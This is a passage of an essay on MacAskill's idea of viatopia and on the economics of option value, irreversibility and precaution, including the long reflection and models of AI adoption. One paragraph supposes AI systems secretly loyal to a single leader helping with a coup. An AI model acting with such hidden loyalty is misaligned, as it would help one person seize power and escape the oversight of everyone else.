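MacAskill sees a lot to be said for this approach, but he doubts that it can cope with many huge problems arriving at once. For example, people may have to choose between speeding up AI to cure diseases sooner and slowing down to invest in wisdom, security and coordination. Disease is an obvious evil, and people can see whether a cure works, but the danger that an authoritarian regime will entrench itself is harder to measure. Someone who tackles the clearest problems first might therefore take the quick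 gains and sacrifice much more in the long run.

The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, replied that if AI might kill everyone soon, that is an urgent near-term problem too. A defender of Popper would probably say the same. MacAskill answered that this danger is harder to evaluate, and that protopianism offers no way to say that one problem is much more important than another.

Popper's defenders can rank problems by how many people they threaten and how hard the damage would be to repair, without a picture of the ideal society. They can also say that they have always cared about keeping options open, since a small reform is easier to undo if it goes wrong. Their method does have trouble with irreversible mistakes, because trial and error works only if people survive the errors and can correct them. But a piecemeal engineer who refuses to run irreversible experiments already accepts much of what MacAskill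 wants.

Another reader, Simon, asks when the two approaches would lead to different actions, given that protopians already pursue many of the same goods. The approaches might differ over a treaty that ended an urgent and dangerous dispute over the Moon but also permanently divided up the rest of space, settling an enormous question before anybody understood it. Such cases are probably less common than the contrast between the two approaches suggests.

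### What would a viatopia contain?

Wiblin also asked whether viatopia is vacuous, since nobody objects to being on course for a very good future. MacAskill conceded that it is deliberately a framework for organizing our thinking. The substance has to come from describing what such a society would have.

He starts from the political philosopher John Rawls, who used the term "primary goods" for things that rational people want whatever else they want, such as health, freedom of thought and material wealth. MacAskill suggests that there are also societal primary goods, which benefit a society whatever future its people are aiming for. He lists five:

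- plenty of material wealth;
- advanced science and technology;
- enough cooperation to prevent wars and other contests that do more harm than good overall;
- the means to benefit from trade;
- a very low risk of catastrophe.

A society could have all five and still drift toward a mediocre future, so MacAskill adds conditions that would help it reach a better one. It should keep many different futures possible. Its people should be able to reflect on their values and want to do so. Better arguments should tend to win its debates over time, and its decision procedures should help people get as much as possible of what they value. Finally, it should be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn these arrangements.

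MacAskill's list therefore includes both low catastrophic risk and open options, but he doesn't say how much of one is worth giving up for the other. In the Strong World Government case, forming the government would lower catastrophic risk but do badly on several of the steering conditions. The list describes this tradeoff well but doesn't settle whether the governments should accept it.

The formal definition helps a little more, because expected value combines both considerations. But using it requires estimating how much losing options reduces expected value. The definition also sets only a minimum. If two courses of action both lead to societies worth more than 0.5B, both societies are viatopias, even if one is much better.

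An intermediate state could be stable and still keep options open, though the two requirements may seem to conflict. Wiblin compared it to a constitutional convention, whose members agree on a process before they agree on results. MacAskill liked the comparison and pointed out that the American founders locked in a system that allows debate, experiment and change, when they could have locked in the absolute power of one family. That would also have been a lasting commitment, but it would have settled most later decisions too.

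Two of the published replies point to gaps in the list. Wei Dai doubts that a society can arrange for better arguments to win, because people disagree strongly about which arguments are better. Mathers notes that the essay doesn't mention concentration of power or wealth. In the interview, MacAskill discussed power first, asking how widely a viatopia should distribute it and whether AIs and future generations should have any. He also asked which major decisions people should postpone, and whether they should make them by voting, auction or some other method. He said these questions mattered more than his current answers, which keep changing.

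MacAskill presented the essay as the first in a series that would later describe viatopia concretely. Forethought's *William MacAskill* page lists no other essay up to April 2026 with "viatopia" in the title, but it lists several on subjects relevant to his questions, such as world government and an international project to develop AGI.

### The long reflection

The best-known candidate for a viatopia is the long reflection, an idea MacAskill and Ord promoted before the word "viatopia" existed. It is a stable period in which humanity is safe from calamity and debates what a flourishing society would be before making irreversible choices. *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) reproduces the research agenda of the Global Priorities Institute, which gives spreading to the stars as an example of a choice that might have to wait.

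The institute's agenda suggests that the long reflection could last "perhaps tens of thousands of years". Torges (2026), in *How long is the long reflection?*, quotes two podcast interviews from 2018 in which MacAskill imagined 10 billion people debating for 10,000 years, and a period of perhaps a million years. By 2026 MacAskill thought that superintelligence could do so much of the thinking that the process might not take long. Torges has the impression that people in the field now take seriously the possibility that a few weeks or months might be enough. *For A Deep Reflection*, a blog essay, reports that Ord never meant the proposal to be very exact, and the essay itself calls a 1,000-year freeze on progress untenable.

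The length of the reflection greatly affects its total risk. Suppose the risk of existential catastrophe during the reflection is 1 in 10,000 per year. The total risk would be about 1% over a century, but 63% over 10,000 years. Keeping the 10,000-year total down to 1% would require reducing the annual risk to about one in a million. The original proposal therefore makes sense only if humanity first becomes extraordinarily safe. According to the EA Forum's *Long reflection* entry, critics argue that becoming so safe would require many of the irreversible decisions that the reflection was supposed to postpone.

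A short reflection avoids most of this risk, but Torges doubts that it would be enough. He distinguishes learning (forming more accurate beliefs) from what he calls becoming (changing what you value). AI could speed up learning enormously. But suppose an AI system correctly told you that, after enough reflection, you would want to fill the universe with a particular crystal. Being told this wouldn't make you want it. To change your values, you would have to go through the experiences yourself, and Torges thinks this takes about as long as it does in an ordinary human life.

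This argument is most convincing if values are partly a matter of choice. If there are moral facts, Torges accepts that AI could probably help us discover them faster, although people might still not care enough to act on them. If he is right, a few months of reflection would mostly give people better ways to pursue the values they already have. That would help if their main problem was not knowing the facts, but it would give up much of the option value of being able to change their minds about what matters.

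### Markets and dispersed power

A viatopia could rely on markets instead of having all of humanity deliberate together, and Simon suggests that this might be the best route. Governments would make sure more than one superintelligence existed, break up monopolies, and tax activities that harm third parties. Nobody would need to decide what the best future was, because it would emerge from what people chose to buy and sell. He appeals to the fundamental theorems of welfare economics, which describe how markets perform under ideal conditions.

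Ord replied that the theorems show less than this. According to the first, an ideal market reaches a point where nobody can gain unless somebody else loses, but a world in which one person has a wonderful life and 8 billion are miserable can meet that condition. According to the second, markets can reach the best outcome if governments first redistribute wealth, but then the redistribution may be mostly responsible for that outcome. Simon agreed that redistribution was important and suggested that existing political institutions might be able to handle it. Markets also leave some decisions less open than they seem. If someone permanently buys a star system, people born later have no say in what happens to it.

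Other versions divide humanity into many communities. MacAskill mentions Robert Nozick's "meta-utopia", in which each community pursues its own ideal, people can leave whenever they like, and nobody can impose an ideal on anyone else. MacAskill's own version relies on people gradually moving to the better societies.

In the interview, MacAskill added that groups with different values could trade. Some people might care mainly about preserving the Earth, while total utilitarians want as many happy lives as possible anywhere. If the first group looks after what is nearby and the second settles distant stars, each might get 99.99% of what it wants. Trade works much less well between groups that want the same resources for rival purposes. His biggest worry is extortion, since a group could threaten to do something horrible to win concessions from others.

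Many people who worry about existential risk want to concentrate power instead, and MacAskill grants that this view is "not insane". If many groups could each build a deadly bioweapon or a misaligned superintelligence, a world with fewer such groups might be safer. If each group has an independent 1% chance of causing an existential catastrophe that leaves nothing of value, humanity's chance of survival is 99% with one group, 90% with ten and 37% with a hundred. For dispersed power to be worth the risk, the future would have to be about 9% better with ten groups than with one, and about 2.7 times as good with a hundred.

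MacAskill still prefers to disperse power, because he thinks a single ruler would probably have the wrong moral views and would be unlikely to improve them. People who win absolute power tend to be ruthless, as Stalin and Mao were, and they stop hearing from anyone who disagrees. If he is right, a factor of 2.7 may not be hard to reach. But the calculation assumes each group's risk is fixed. Rivals might cut corners to get ahead of each other, which would make dispersed power more dangerous, or they might keep each other in check.

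### Proposals for keeping decisions open

MacAskill had already suggested several practical measures in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025). He presents them as ideas that nobody has vetted in depth, and warns that some may do harm and some may be in tension with reducing existential risk.

The simplest approach is to make important commitments temporary. Any major new law or institution would include a reauthorization clause, so that it would lapse after, say, 20 years unless people renewed it. If AI greatly sped up events, the period could instead be a fixed amount of computation. Thomas Jefferson argued for something similar in a letter to James Madison, writing that "the earth belongs always to the living generation" and that every constitution and law therefore naturally expires after 19 years.

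A more recent precedent is Intelsat, the multinational project that built the first global satellite communications network. Its founders began with interim agreements. Negotiations for definitive agreements started five years later, and these came into force after another four years. Forethought credits the temporary terms with helping to persuade countries other than the United States to join. This is encouraging evidence that states will sign a provisional agreement and later replace it, but it is only one case, and failing to agree about satellites would not have threatened anyone's survival.

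MacAskill thinks temporary commitments are most attractive for questions nobody yet knows the right answer to, such as what rights to give AI systems. They would keep those questions open for the next generation. But protective agreements would also lapse unless renewed. If a ban on bioweapons came up for renewal every 20 years and each renewal had a 95% chance of success, the ban would have only an 81% chance of lasting a century. One remedy would be to make the governing institutions temporary and leave the ban in force.

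Another proposal is to delay claims on resources in space. The Sun produces about a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, so a country or company that captured much of it could outgrow all the others without using force. Nearly all the resources that anyone will ever use lie beyond the solar system, and the first allocation of them might last indefinitely. Governments could ban certain claims or require international approval for them. They could also agree on restrictions that would begin only when the space economy reached 1% the size of the Earth's. Such limits would leave undecided who owns almost everything and reduce the incentive to race. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* describes how a free-for-all could push people to burn up resources just to arrive first.

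But delay might leave humanity on one planet for longer. 80,000 Hours' *Space governance* points out that a spacefaring civilization would be resilient to disasters that affect only one world. Governments could reduce this risk by allowing small settlements while postponing large claims of ownership. A country that ignored an agreement to delay would still gain an advantage over those that kept it, and MacAskill himself thinks the world will probably not choose to delay.

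He also wants to prevent autocracy, which would keep open the decision about who governs. Soldiers and officials have been able to refuse to take part in a coup, but AI systems might be loyal to a single leader, perhaps secretly. Governments could require AI systems to obey the law and refuse to help with coups, and could buy military AI from several suppliers so that nobody controlled all of it. These measures seem to carry little risk of catastrophe. MacAskill's suggestions for stopping autocracies from dominating the world seem riskier. They include speeding up AI development in democracies and restricting exports to their rivals, and Forethought acknowledges that such actions could feed an international arms race.

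The most ambitious proposal is to slow down the intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems would do AI research themselves and improve very quickly. This would delay many decisions at once and give people time to understand what was happening. But if one country slows down, another may speed up. MacAskill replies that political leaders have little reason to want an economy that doubles every six months, and that spying would make cheating hard to hide. According to a research summary Forethought published in October 2026, the United States could also probably slow down without falling behind, because its main advantage over China is about nine times as much computing power for AI.

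Slowing down would be easier if one country was far ahead, or if there was only one international project. But then a single organization might become powerful enough to rule the world, which would close many more decisions than the delay had kept open. MacAskill therefore prefers to divide power within the leading country or among a coalition of democracies.

One reader, Tristan Katz, argues that if the arrival of superintelligence is as dangerous as MacAskill believes, postponing it until people can make it safe should take priority over any positive vision. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that the campaigns for a pause he has seen look counterproductive to him, and that more modest regulation would be much easier to achieve. He also worries that a pause could make the eventual intelligence explosion faster. If AI software stopped improving while companies continued to accumulate chips, AI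 systems would have far more computing power when they began to automate research than they would have had without the pause.

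## How do economists calculate the value of waiting?

Most of these proposals ask people to put off a large decision, and delay usually means giving something up. In the 1970s, economists studying whether to build on wild land worked out a way to tell when delay is worthwhile. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher published their model in 1974, Claude Henry published a similar one the same year, and Michael Hanemann later put it in a simpler form. Economists call it the AFHH model, after their initials.

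### A model with two periods

A manager controls a tract of wild land for two periods. She can develop it now, later, or never, and development is permanent. She knows what the land is worth today, either wild or developed, but not what it will be worth later. For example, one of its plants might turn out to contain a useful drug.

Fisher and Hanemann's *Option Value* (1989) makes two more assumptions. The first is that benefits are proportional to the area developed, so the best choice is always to develop everything or nothing. The second is that what the manager learns doesn't depend on what she does with the land. She learns about the plant from research, and bulldozing its habitat would teach her nothing about it.

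Let D be the value in the second period of having the land developed, and P the value of having it preserved. Let G be the extra benefit of developing in the first period instead of waiting. All three are present values, and E[ ] stands for an expected value. The manager's choices are then worth:

- Develop now: G + E[D]
- Wait, but learn nothing before choosing: max(E[D], E[P])
- Wait, and learn the true values before choosing: E[max(D, P)]

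Here "max" means the larger of the two. If she learns nothing, she compares the averages and picks one use for the land. If she learns the true values, she can pick the better use in every case. Option value is the difference between the two kinds of waiting:

Option value = E[max(D, P)] − max(E[D], E[P])

Option value can't be negative, because the manager is free to ignore what she learns. Whatever she discovers, the better of the two uses is at least as good as development and at least as good as preservation, so its average value must be at least as high as the average for either one. This is a case of Jensen's inequality. Option value is zero if the same use turns out to be best in every case, because then what she learns never changes her decision.

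### An example

Suppose developing later is worth 10 for certain, and developing now earns an extra 2. Preservation will be worth either 2 or 16, with equal odds.

| Plan | If preservation is worth 2 | If preservation is worth 16 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Develop now | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Wait, then develop whatever happens | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Wait, then preserve whatever happens | 2 | 16 | 9 |
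| Wait, learn, then choose | 10 | 16 | 13 |

A manager who ignores learning compares the first three rows and develops now, because 12 is better than 10 or 9. But if she expects to learn the value of preservation in time, she should wait, because waiting is then worth 13. Option value is 13 − 10, or 3. All of it comes from the half of cases in which preservation is worth 16, where learning lets her avoid a loss of 6.

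The manager waits because developing early would earn 2 but give up the option to decide later, which is worth more. She is not avoiding risk, since she cares only about the average result and would take a fair bet.

*Uncertainty, Information, and Irreversible Investments* (Graham-Tomasi, 1985) gives a formula for how large the early benefit must be to justify developing now. Graham-Tomasi calls this amount the quasi-option tax. It is the probability that the manager would later want to undo the development, multiplied by how much she would lose by being unable to. In the example, that is 0.5 × 6, or 3. If the government charged her 3 for developing early, she would make the right choice even if she didn't consider that she might learn more later.

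Graham-Tomasi also shows that the tax rises when the future is more uncertain. If preservation could be worth 0 or 18 instead of 2 or 16, its average would still be 9, but option value would rise from 3 to 4. It rises even though the worst case is worse, because the manager can avoid the worst case by developing and keeps all of the gain in the best case.

The value of waiting also depends on how accurate the information is. Suppose the manager's study is right only 80% of the time. If it reports a high value, preservation is worth 13.2 on average and she preserves the land. If it reports a low value, she develops. Waiting is now worth 11.6 instead of 13, so she should develop today after all. The study would have to be right about 86% of the time to justify the delay. If it were right less than 57% of the time, it would be worthless, because she would develop the land whatever it reported.

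### The three conditions

The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, stresses that waiting has option value only if the future is uncertain, the decision is irreversible, and useful information will arrive in time.

If the manager already knows that preservation will be worth exactly 9, she has nothing to learn by waiting and should develop now. She should also develop now if the value is uncertain but she will find it out only after the second period is over.

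If the manager could restore developed land for free, she could develop now and still benefit just as much from learning. Developing now would be worth 15, compared with 13 for waiting. More realistically, restoring the land might cost something. Each unit of cost lowers the value of developing now by half a unit, because she restores the land only half the time. Waiting becomes the better choice once restoration costs more than 4, so development doesn't have to be permanent for waiting to be worthwhile.

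The conditions also explain why some delays are pointless. A government that postpones a decision for 20 years and does no research gives up the benefits of acting sooner and gains little in return. So does a government that learns a great deal but can no longer act on it. MacAskill's reauthorization clauses, for instance, have option value only if people can tell by the renewal date whether a law is working, and can still repeal it.

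### How large is option value in practice?

Fisher and Hanemann tried the method on a wild relative of corn that botanists had discovered in the mountains of Jalisco, Mexico. Unlike ordinary corn, it grows back every year, and it resists several major diseases. If its habitat had been developed before botanists found it, the plant would have died out.

Fisher and Hanemann assumed a 25% chance that preserving the habitat would bring any benefit, with a best case of $6.82 billion. The expected future benefits were $763 million for preservation and $3.111 billion for development, but preservation still had an option value of $328 million. Someone who ignored the prospect of learning more later would develop the land if the immediate benefits were even slightly positive, while someone who anticipated learning would require them to exceed $328 million. The example, which they admit is partly hypothetical,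 shows that an option can be worth keeping even when the expected benefits of the alternative are about four times as large.

Estimates from real cases are scarce, and they differ on how much option value matters. The OECD reports a 2002 study of Costa Rican forests by Bulte and colleagues, in which uncertainty justified conserving more forest but mattered less than ordinary questions such as how to value the forest's benefits to the rest of the world. In a survey about cleaning up Clear Lake in Iowa, Corrigan and colleagues found that the cost of giving up a chance to learn was more than 75% of what people would pay for the improvement. But the survey had only 158 respondents, and people answering a survey may dislike being rushed for reasons unrelated to option value.

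Each of these cases involves one lake or forest, and researchers could at least describe what they hoped to learn. Nobody has a comparable estimate for the value of keeping a civilization's institutions open.

### Is this the same as a firm's option to invest?

In finance, an option is a contract that lets you buy something later at a price fixed today. In their 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty*, Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck pointed out that a firm with an investment opportunity holds something similar, because it can invest today or wait to see how the market develops.

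*Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher 1997) describes a model of a factory that makes one widget a year forever. The factory costs $1,000 to build, which the firm can't recover. Widgets sell for $100 this year. From next year on, they will sell for either $150 or $50, with equal odds. The interest rate is 10%. Building now brings in $1,100 on average, for a profit of $100. If the firm waits a year, it can choose to build only if the price rises, in which case it makes $650. Half of $650, discounted by a year, is about $295. The option to wait is worth the difference between $295 and $100, or about $195.

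Fisher argues that this is the same quantity as in the AFHH model. To prove it, he substitutes the values of the land into the firm's formulas. Building the factory now corresponds to developing the land now, and not building it corresponds to waiting without expecting to learn. He then subtracts the value of the opportunity without learning from its value with learning. The terms for developing now appear in both and cancel, which leaves the AFHH formula.

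The cancellation doesn't always work, because each of the two values is the larger of two numbers, and the larger one may come from waiting in one case and from developing now in the other. With learning, the manager does best by waiting, which gets her 13. Without learning, she does best by developing now, which gets her 12. The value of postponing is therefore 1, not 3.

Mensink and Requate (2003), in *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent*, point out that Fisher's proof is flawed. They split the Dixit–Pindyck value into the AFHH value and a "pure postponement value", which is what the manager gains or loses by waiting if she learns nothing. In the example, learning adds 3 and postponement loses 2, so the Dixit–Pindyck value is 1. Aslaksen and Synnestvedt (2004), in *Are the Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Henry-Hanemann Option Values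 Equivalent?*, partly defend Fisher. They show that the two values can coincide when the manager would have waited anyway, which they think Fisher implicitly assumed.

Using the wrong option value can easily lead to the wrong decision. Traeger's *What's the Option?* (2013) starts from the usual cost-benefit test, which compares developing now with never developing. In its example, developing now is worth 12 and never developing is worth 9, a margin of 3. The AFHH option value is also 3, so comparing it with this margin suggests a tie, even though waiting is strictly better. The comparison omits what Traeger calls the simple option value, which is the value of being able to develop later even without learning. Here it is 1, because developing later is worth 10 and never developing is worth 9. Adding it to the AFHH value gives 4, which correctly shows that waiting is better than developing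 now by 1.

Learning therefore adds 3 to the value of waiting, but waiting is worth only 1 more than developing today. Anyone deciding how much danger to accept to keep an option open needs the second number, because using the first would lead them to accept too much.

An older concept, also called option value, has little to do with either. Suppose you have a 50% chance of wanting to visit a park next year, and the visit would be worth $100 to you. Your expected benefit is $50, but you might pay $55 today to make sure the park stays open. The extra $5 is the option value. It depends on how you feel about risk, much like the price of insurance, and it can be negative. It doesn't require you to learn anything. Arrow and Fisher called their own concept "quasi-option value" to distinguish it from this one, though many economists later dropped the "quasi".

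### Precautions can be irreversible too

The obvious way to keep options open in the land model is to leave the land alone, but in other problems inaction sometimes causes the permanent loss.

Fisher and Hanemann (1986), in *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection*, consider a lake that slowly fills with nutrients from sewage. Algae spread and the trout die out. If the authorities clean up the water too late, another species may have permanently taken the trout's place. Acting keeps the authorities' options open in this case, because if they build a treatment plant and later learn that the lake was in no danger, they can switch it off.

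Fisher and Hanemann call a period "critical" if failing to act in it means that it will never again be worth acting. Suppose the authorities are deciding whether to act to save a lake. In a critical period, the prospect of learning more strengthens the case for acting now, because anything they learn later will be useless if they haven't acted. If they have one more chance, however, they could learn something next year and still save the lake. Fisher and Hanemann show that the prospect of learning may then either strengthen or weaken the case for acting today. They suspect that it usually strengthens the case, but say that only case studies can settle the matter.

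The authorities can switch off the treatment plant, but they can't get back the money they spent building it, which economists call a sunk cost. The OECD notes that climate policy involves the same trade-off between permanent damage and sunk costs, on a much larger scale.

Suppose unchecked warming has a 50% chance of causing 10 units of damage, and a program costing 4 units would prevent all of it. If the government can't learn more by waiting, it should pay for the program now, because 4 is less than the expected damage of 5. Now suppose it will learn next decade whether the damage will occur, but by then 2 units of any damage will be unavoidable. If the damage will occur, the government loses 2 and pays 4 for the program. If not, it loses nothing. The expected cost of waiting is 3, which is less than the 4 it would pay to act now, so it should wait.

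The prospect of learning has therefore weakened the case for precaution. Waiting keeps open the option of never paying for the program, and in this case that option is worth more than the option of preventing all the damage. The result reverses if waiting makes more than 4 units of the damage unavoidable. At 5 units, for example, the expected cost of waiting would be 4.5, and the government should act now.

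Charles Kolstad in 1996 and Alistair and David Ulph in 1997 studied these opposing irreversibilities in models of climate policy. Neither study found that the prospect of learning always favours cutting emissions sooner. Political commitments can also make either choice hard to reverse. Graham-Tomasi points out that once the law protects a wilderness area, reopening it might be politically impossible, in which case preserving it is hardly more flexible than developing it. An international treaty to leave space unclaimed might be similarly hard to undo.

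Expecting better information can favour either caution or risk. In Graham-Tomasi's model of land development, a manager who expects a more informative study develops less land now. This holds even when she has the option of developing only part of the land, as long as each extra acre is worth less than the last. But Larry Epstein had already shown in 1980 that there is no general rule. People who expect good information might reasonably take more risk today, because they expect to find out in time if something is going wrong.

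Attitudes to risk can also matter. In a 2000 model, Christian Gollier, Bruno Jullien and Nicolas Treich found that the answer depends on how quickly people become more tolerant of risk as they get richer. Economists including Narain, Hanemann and Fisher were still trying to establish the exact conditions in 2007, when *The irreversibility effect in environmental decisionmaking* was published.

The original formula still holds. If the manager compares two kinds of waiting, learning can only help. But the value of learning doesn't by itself show that we should choose the option that looks cautious. To show that, we have to compare how useful the information would be after each choice. This was easy in the original model only because information was useless after development.

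### Learning by waiting and learning by acting

So far we have assumed that information arrives by itself, or from research that doesn't depend on the decision. That is reasonable for a rare plant, but much less so for a new technology or form of government, whose problems we may discover only by trying it.

Two recent economic models of artificial intelligence reach opposite conclusions, largely because they make different assumptions about this. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model an economy with many sectors, each of which can switch to a technology that grows faster than the old one. The technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If it does, some of the sectors that have adopted it will be unable to switch back.

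In their illustration, there is a 20% chance that a disaster is coming, and if so, it takes an average of 20 years to arrive. Half of the sectors using the technology will be unable to stop using it. The longer society goes without a disaster, the less likely one becomes, with the probability falling from 20% to about 8% after 20 years and about 3% after 40. So the best plan is to start with the sectors where the damage would be smallest and add the others as confidence grows. If the new technology grows 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, full adoption takes about 40 years.

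If the technology grows 1.8 percentage points faster, full adoption takes almost 60 years. Faster growth slows adoption because the model assumes that a more capable technology also does more damage when people misuse it, so the possible losses grow faster too. And because the technology will be so valuable in the distant future, a few years' delay makes little difference to the total. The result depends on the damage being large. In sectors where the damage would be smaller than the technology's output, faster growth leads to faster adoption.

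Acemoglu and Lensman also find that private firms adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. The same problem can arise with other irreversible decisions, since the people who make them may own only a small share of the options they destroy. Taxes could correct this, or regulators could keep the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until it had a better record.

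All of this assumes that society learns at the same speed no matter how few sectors adopt the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this assumption by arguing that people can recognize many misuses before a technology is widespread, but they leave learning from early adoption to future work.

Gans (2024) takes up that question in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*. He contrasts the learning in their model, which he calls "lab learning," with learning by doing, in which society discovers harm only by using the technology. Under learning by doing, wider use in the first period makes people more likely to notice the harm before the second.

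It is easiest to see what difference this makes with some numbers. Suppose a technology brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, and has a 35% chance of also causing harm of 3 in each. On average it does slightly more harm than good, so without any prospect of learning nobody should adopt it. Ignoring discounting, the choices are worth:

| Choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Never adopt | 0 |
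| Adopt everywhere, and stop if it proves harmful | 0.60 |
| Adopt everywhere, with no way to stop | −0.10 |
| Adopt in half of cases with no way to reverse these, then expand if no harm appears | 0.10 |
| Wait for a laboratory to settle the question, then adopt if safe | 0.65 |

If people can reverse the adoption, they should adopt at once, even though they expect a loss in the first period, because they will learn from the experience. If they can't reverse it, they shouldn't adopt everywhere, but a limited trial is still slightly better than never adopting. Waiting is best only because a laboratory can produce the information in the meantime. Without the laboratory, they would learn nothing by waiting.

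Gans's general results follow the same pattern. When adoption is reversible, learning by doing is a reason to speed up. When adoption is irreversible, the effect depends on what people initially believe. Learning makes optimists more cautious, because they would otherwise have adopted everything, and it can persuade pessimists to try something they would otherwise have rejected. Learning in the lab never gives anyone a reason to adopt sooner.

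Which model is closer to the truth depends on the danger. Laboratory tests work well for some dangers, such as the side effects of a new drug. Gans argues that they work less well when the harm depends on how people respond. A social media algorithm may look harmless in a short trial and still change how millions of people behave once everyone uses it. The same is probably true of constitutions. Philosophers could debate a world government for a century and still miss a problem that its citizens would notice soon after it took power.

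This is awkward for the long reflection, which relies mainly on lab learning. It counts in favour of MacAskill's other suggestion, that many communities try different ways of living. If one fails, the others can learn from it. But the experiments have to be small and separate enough that a failure doesn't spread.

Gans adds that being able to stop isn't enough if there is nothing to switch to. By the time a harm becomes clear, one design may be so far ahead that the alternatives are no longer practical. He cites nuclear power, where early choices made for military reasons shaped later reactors. He therefore recommends funding designs that the market neglects, so that regulators have alternatives.

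Both models are limited because they measure harm as a loss that people survive and can respond to. Gans is mostly concerned with lost jobs, misinformation and cyberattacks. Like Popper's trial and error, learning by doing works only if people survive their mistakes. It could suit a risky political experiment in one country, but not a pathogen that would kill everyone the first time it escaped.

### Two precautionary principles

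This economic conception of irreversibility is one of two that Sunstein describes. He uses option value to improve on the precautionary principle, a vague principle of environmental law which says, roughly, that regulators shouldn't wait for proof before acting against a serious danger. He proposes two versions that are more precise.

Under Cass Sunstein's Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle, regulators who don't yet know how likely or serious an irreversible harm is should be willing to pay now to keep the ability to prevent it later. They are buying an option, so they shouldn't pay more than the option is worth.

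Under Sunstein's Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle, policymakers should take special precautions against the very worst outcomes, even unlikely ones. Sunstein gives several reasons. People often underestimate the expected loss from an improbable disaster. Politicians tend to put off precautions when the costs are immediate and the benefits come long after they leave office. Sometimes nobody knows how probable a disaster is, and then it may make sense to rule out the worst case if the cost isn't too high.

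For many problems, both principles support the same action. Protecting the climate, for example, preserves flexibility and reduces the chance of a catastrophe. The principles conflict when keeping an option open makes catastrophe more likely. In the Strong World Government case, the first principle gives governments a reason to stay out of an arrangement they could never leave, while the second gives them a reason to join, because joining removes a 1% chance that everyone dies. The second principle might also give them a reason to stay out, if they think a permanent world government could itself become a catastrophe.

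Adding a risk of fire to the land example illustrates the conflict. Suppose that undeveloped land might burn before the second period, and that a fire would make it worthless for either development or preservation. Land that has already been developed is safe. Waiting was worth 13 and developing now was worth 12, so the manager should wait only if the chance of fire is below her break-even risk of 1 in 13, or about 7.7%. If the chance of fire is 1% a year, and we again ignore discounting, waiting seven years to learn what the land is worth is still better than developing now, but waiting eight is not. If she mistakenly used the full option value of 3, she would accept a risk of up to 23%, at which waiting would leave her 2 worse off on average than developing now.

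When the manager knows the probabilities, she can use this calculation to decide what to do and doesn't need either principle. If she doesn't know the chance of fire, she would wait for the study under one principle and get the land out of danger first under the other.

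## Do we owe future people a choice as well as safety?

The manager in the land model wants to keep her options open only because she expects to choose better later. But many people value choice for its own sake when a decision shapes their own lives. If parents choose their daughter's career, she may reasonably feel that they took something from her, even if they happened to pick the one she would have chosen herself.

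Options may have instrumental value, meaning they matter because they lead to better results, or intrinsic value, meaning they matter even when the results would be the same. Which kind of value they have affects how much danger humanity should accept to keep a decision open.

### Counting an option twice

A permanent constitution that leaders might impose today would be worth, say, 0.75V on average, where V is the future's potential value. If people spend a century learning first, and survive, they will choose one worth 0.90V. The option value is the difference of 0.15V, which the 0.90V already includes. The break-even risk of not surviving the century is about 17%, because a five-sixths chance of 0.90V is worth 0.75V.

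Adding a further 0.15V to the flexible path as a bonus for keeping options open would count the same benefit twice. The path's apparent value would rise to 1.05V, which is more than the future could be worth, and the break-even risk would seem to be almost 29%. Someone who added the bonus would therefore choose to wait at a 25% risk of extinction, although waiting would be worth only 0.675V.

If options have only instrumental value, keeping them open is just part of maximizing expected value, once we account for what we might learn later.

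The intrinsic value of choice adds to the value of the flexible path. Suppose it is worth 0.03V for future people to choose their own constitution, apart from anything the constitution does for them. The flexible path is then worth 0.93V if humanity survives, and the break-even risk rises from 16.7% to 19.4%.

Subtracting value from a future because its people have lost choices may count the same loss twice. If V measures everything good about a future, it already includes the value of self-government. In the Strong World Government case, part of the 5% loss comes from authoritarian control over citizens, so anyone who subtracts more for their lost choices has to check that the 5% doesn't already cover them.

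Suppose the leaders know for certain which constitution is better, and know that later generations would choose it too. Letting those generations choose then has no option value. But if choosing has an intrinsic value of 0.03V, letting them choose is worth an extinction risk of up to 3.2%. On Bostrom's conservative estimate of 10^16 future lives, a risk that high means an expected loss of more than 300 trillion lives so that people can choose what they would have got anyway. Most of us would presumably refuse, which suggests that we value choice in itself at much less than 3% of the future, if at all. But the case is artificial, since real leaders can only guess what later generations would want, so our intuitions about it may be unreliable.

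### What does a preference for flexibility show?

Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, gives a precise economic account of why someone might want more options. In his model, a person first chooses a menu and later picks one item from it. If she knew what she would want, she could judge each menu by its best item, and combining two menus would never improve on the better of them. Kreps assumes that a menu is at least as good as any part of it, but allows the combination of two menus to be strictly better than either.

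Ahn and Sarver (2013), in *Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice*, give the example of someone who doesn't know whether she will want salad or steak for dinner. Suppose each meal is worth 10 to her if she is in the mood for it and 4 if she isn't, with equal odds. A restaurant that serves only one of them is worth 7 to her on average, and one that serves both is worth 10. Kreps's theorem shows that, under one further condition, we can always describe a preference like this as uncertainty about future tastes. The option value formula applies here again, but the uncertainty is about her mood instead of facts about the land.

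The theorem shows that wanting a larger menu can be rational, but not that freedom is valuable in itself. If anything, it weakens the case for that view, because uncertainty about tastes is enough to explain the preference. On this account, a dish that the diner would never order in any mood doesn't make the menu more valuable.

The theorem doesn't even show that she is uncertain in the ordinary sense. Gorno and Natenzon prove in *Subjective ambiguity and preference for flexibility* that the same preference also fits someone who is extremely pessimistic about her own future tastes. Sadowski points out in *Conditional Preference for Flexibility* (2009) that earlier models can't separate how likely a taste is from how strong it would be. A 10% chance of a craving worth 30 affects her choice of restaurant as much as a 30% chance of a craving worth 10. Ahn and Sarver solve this by also looking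 at what she later orders. Their method doesn't work for a civilization, because nobody today can observe what people will choose in 2500.

Kreps's diner also differs from us in that she picks a menu for herself, whereas we would be picking one for other people. Uncertainty about what they will want gives us a reason to leave them options only if we care whether they get what they want. A dictator who is sure of his own values and indifferent to everyone else's can accept the theorem and still lock in his preferred constitution.

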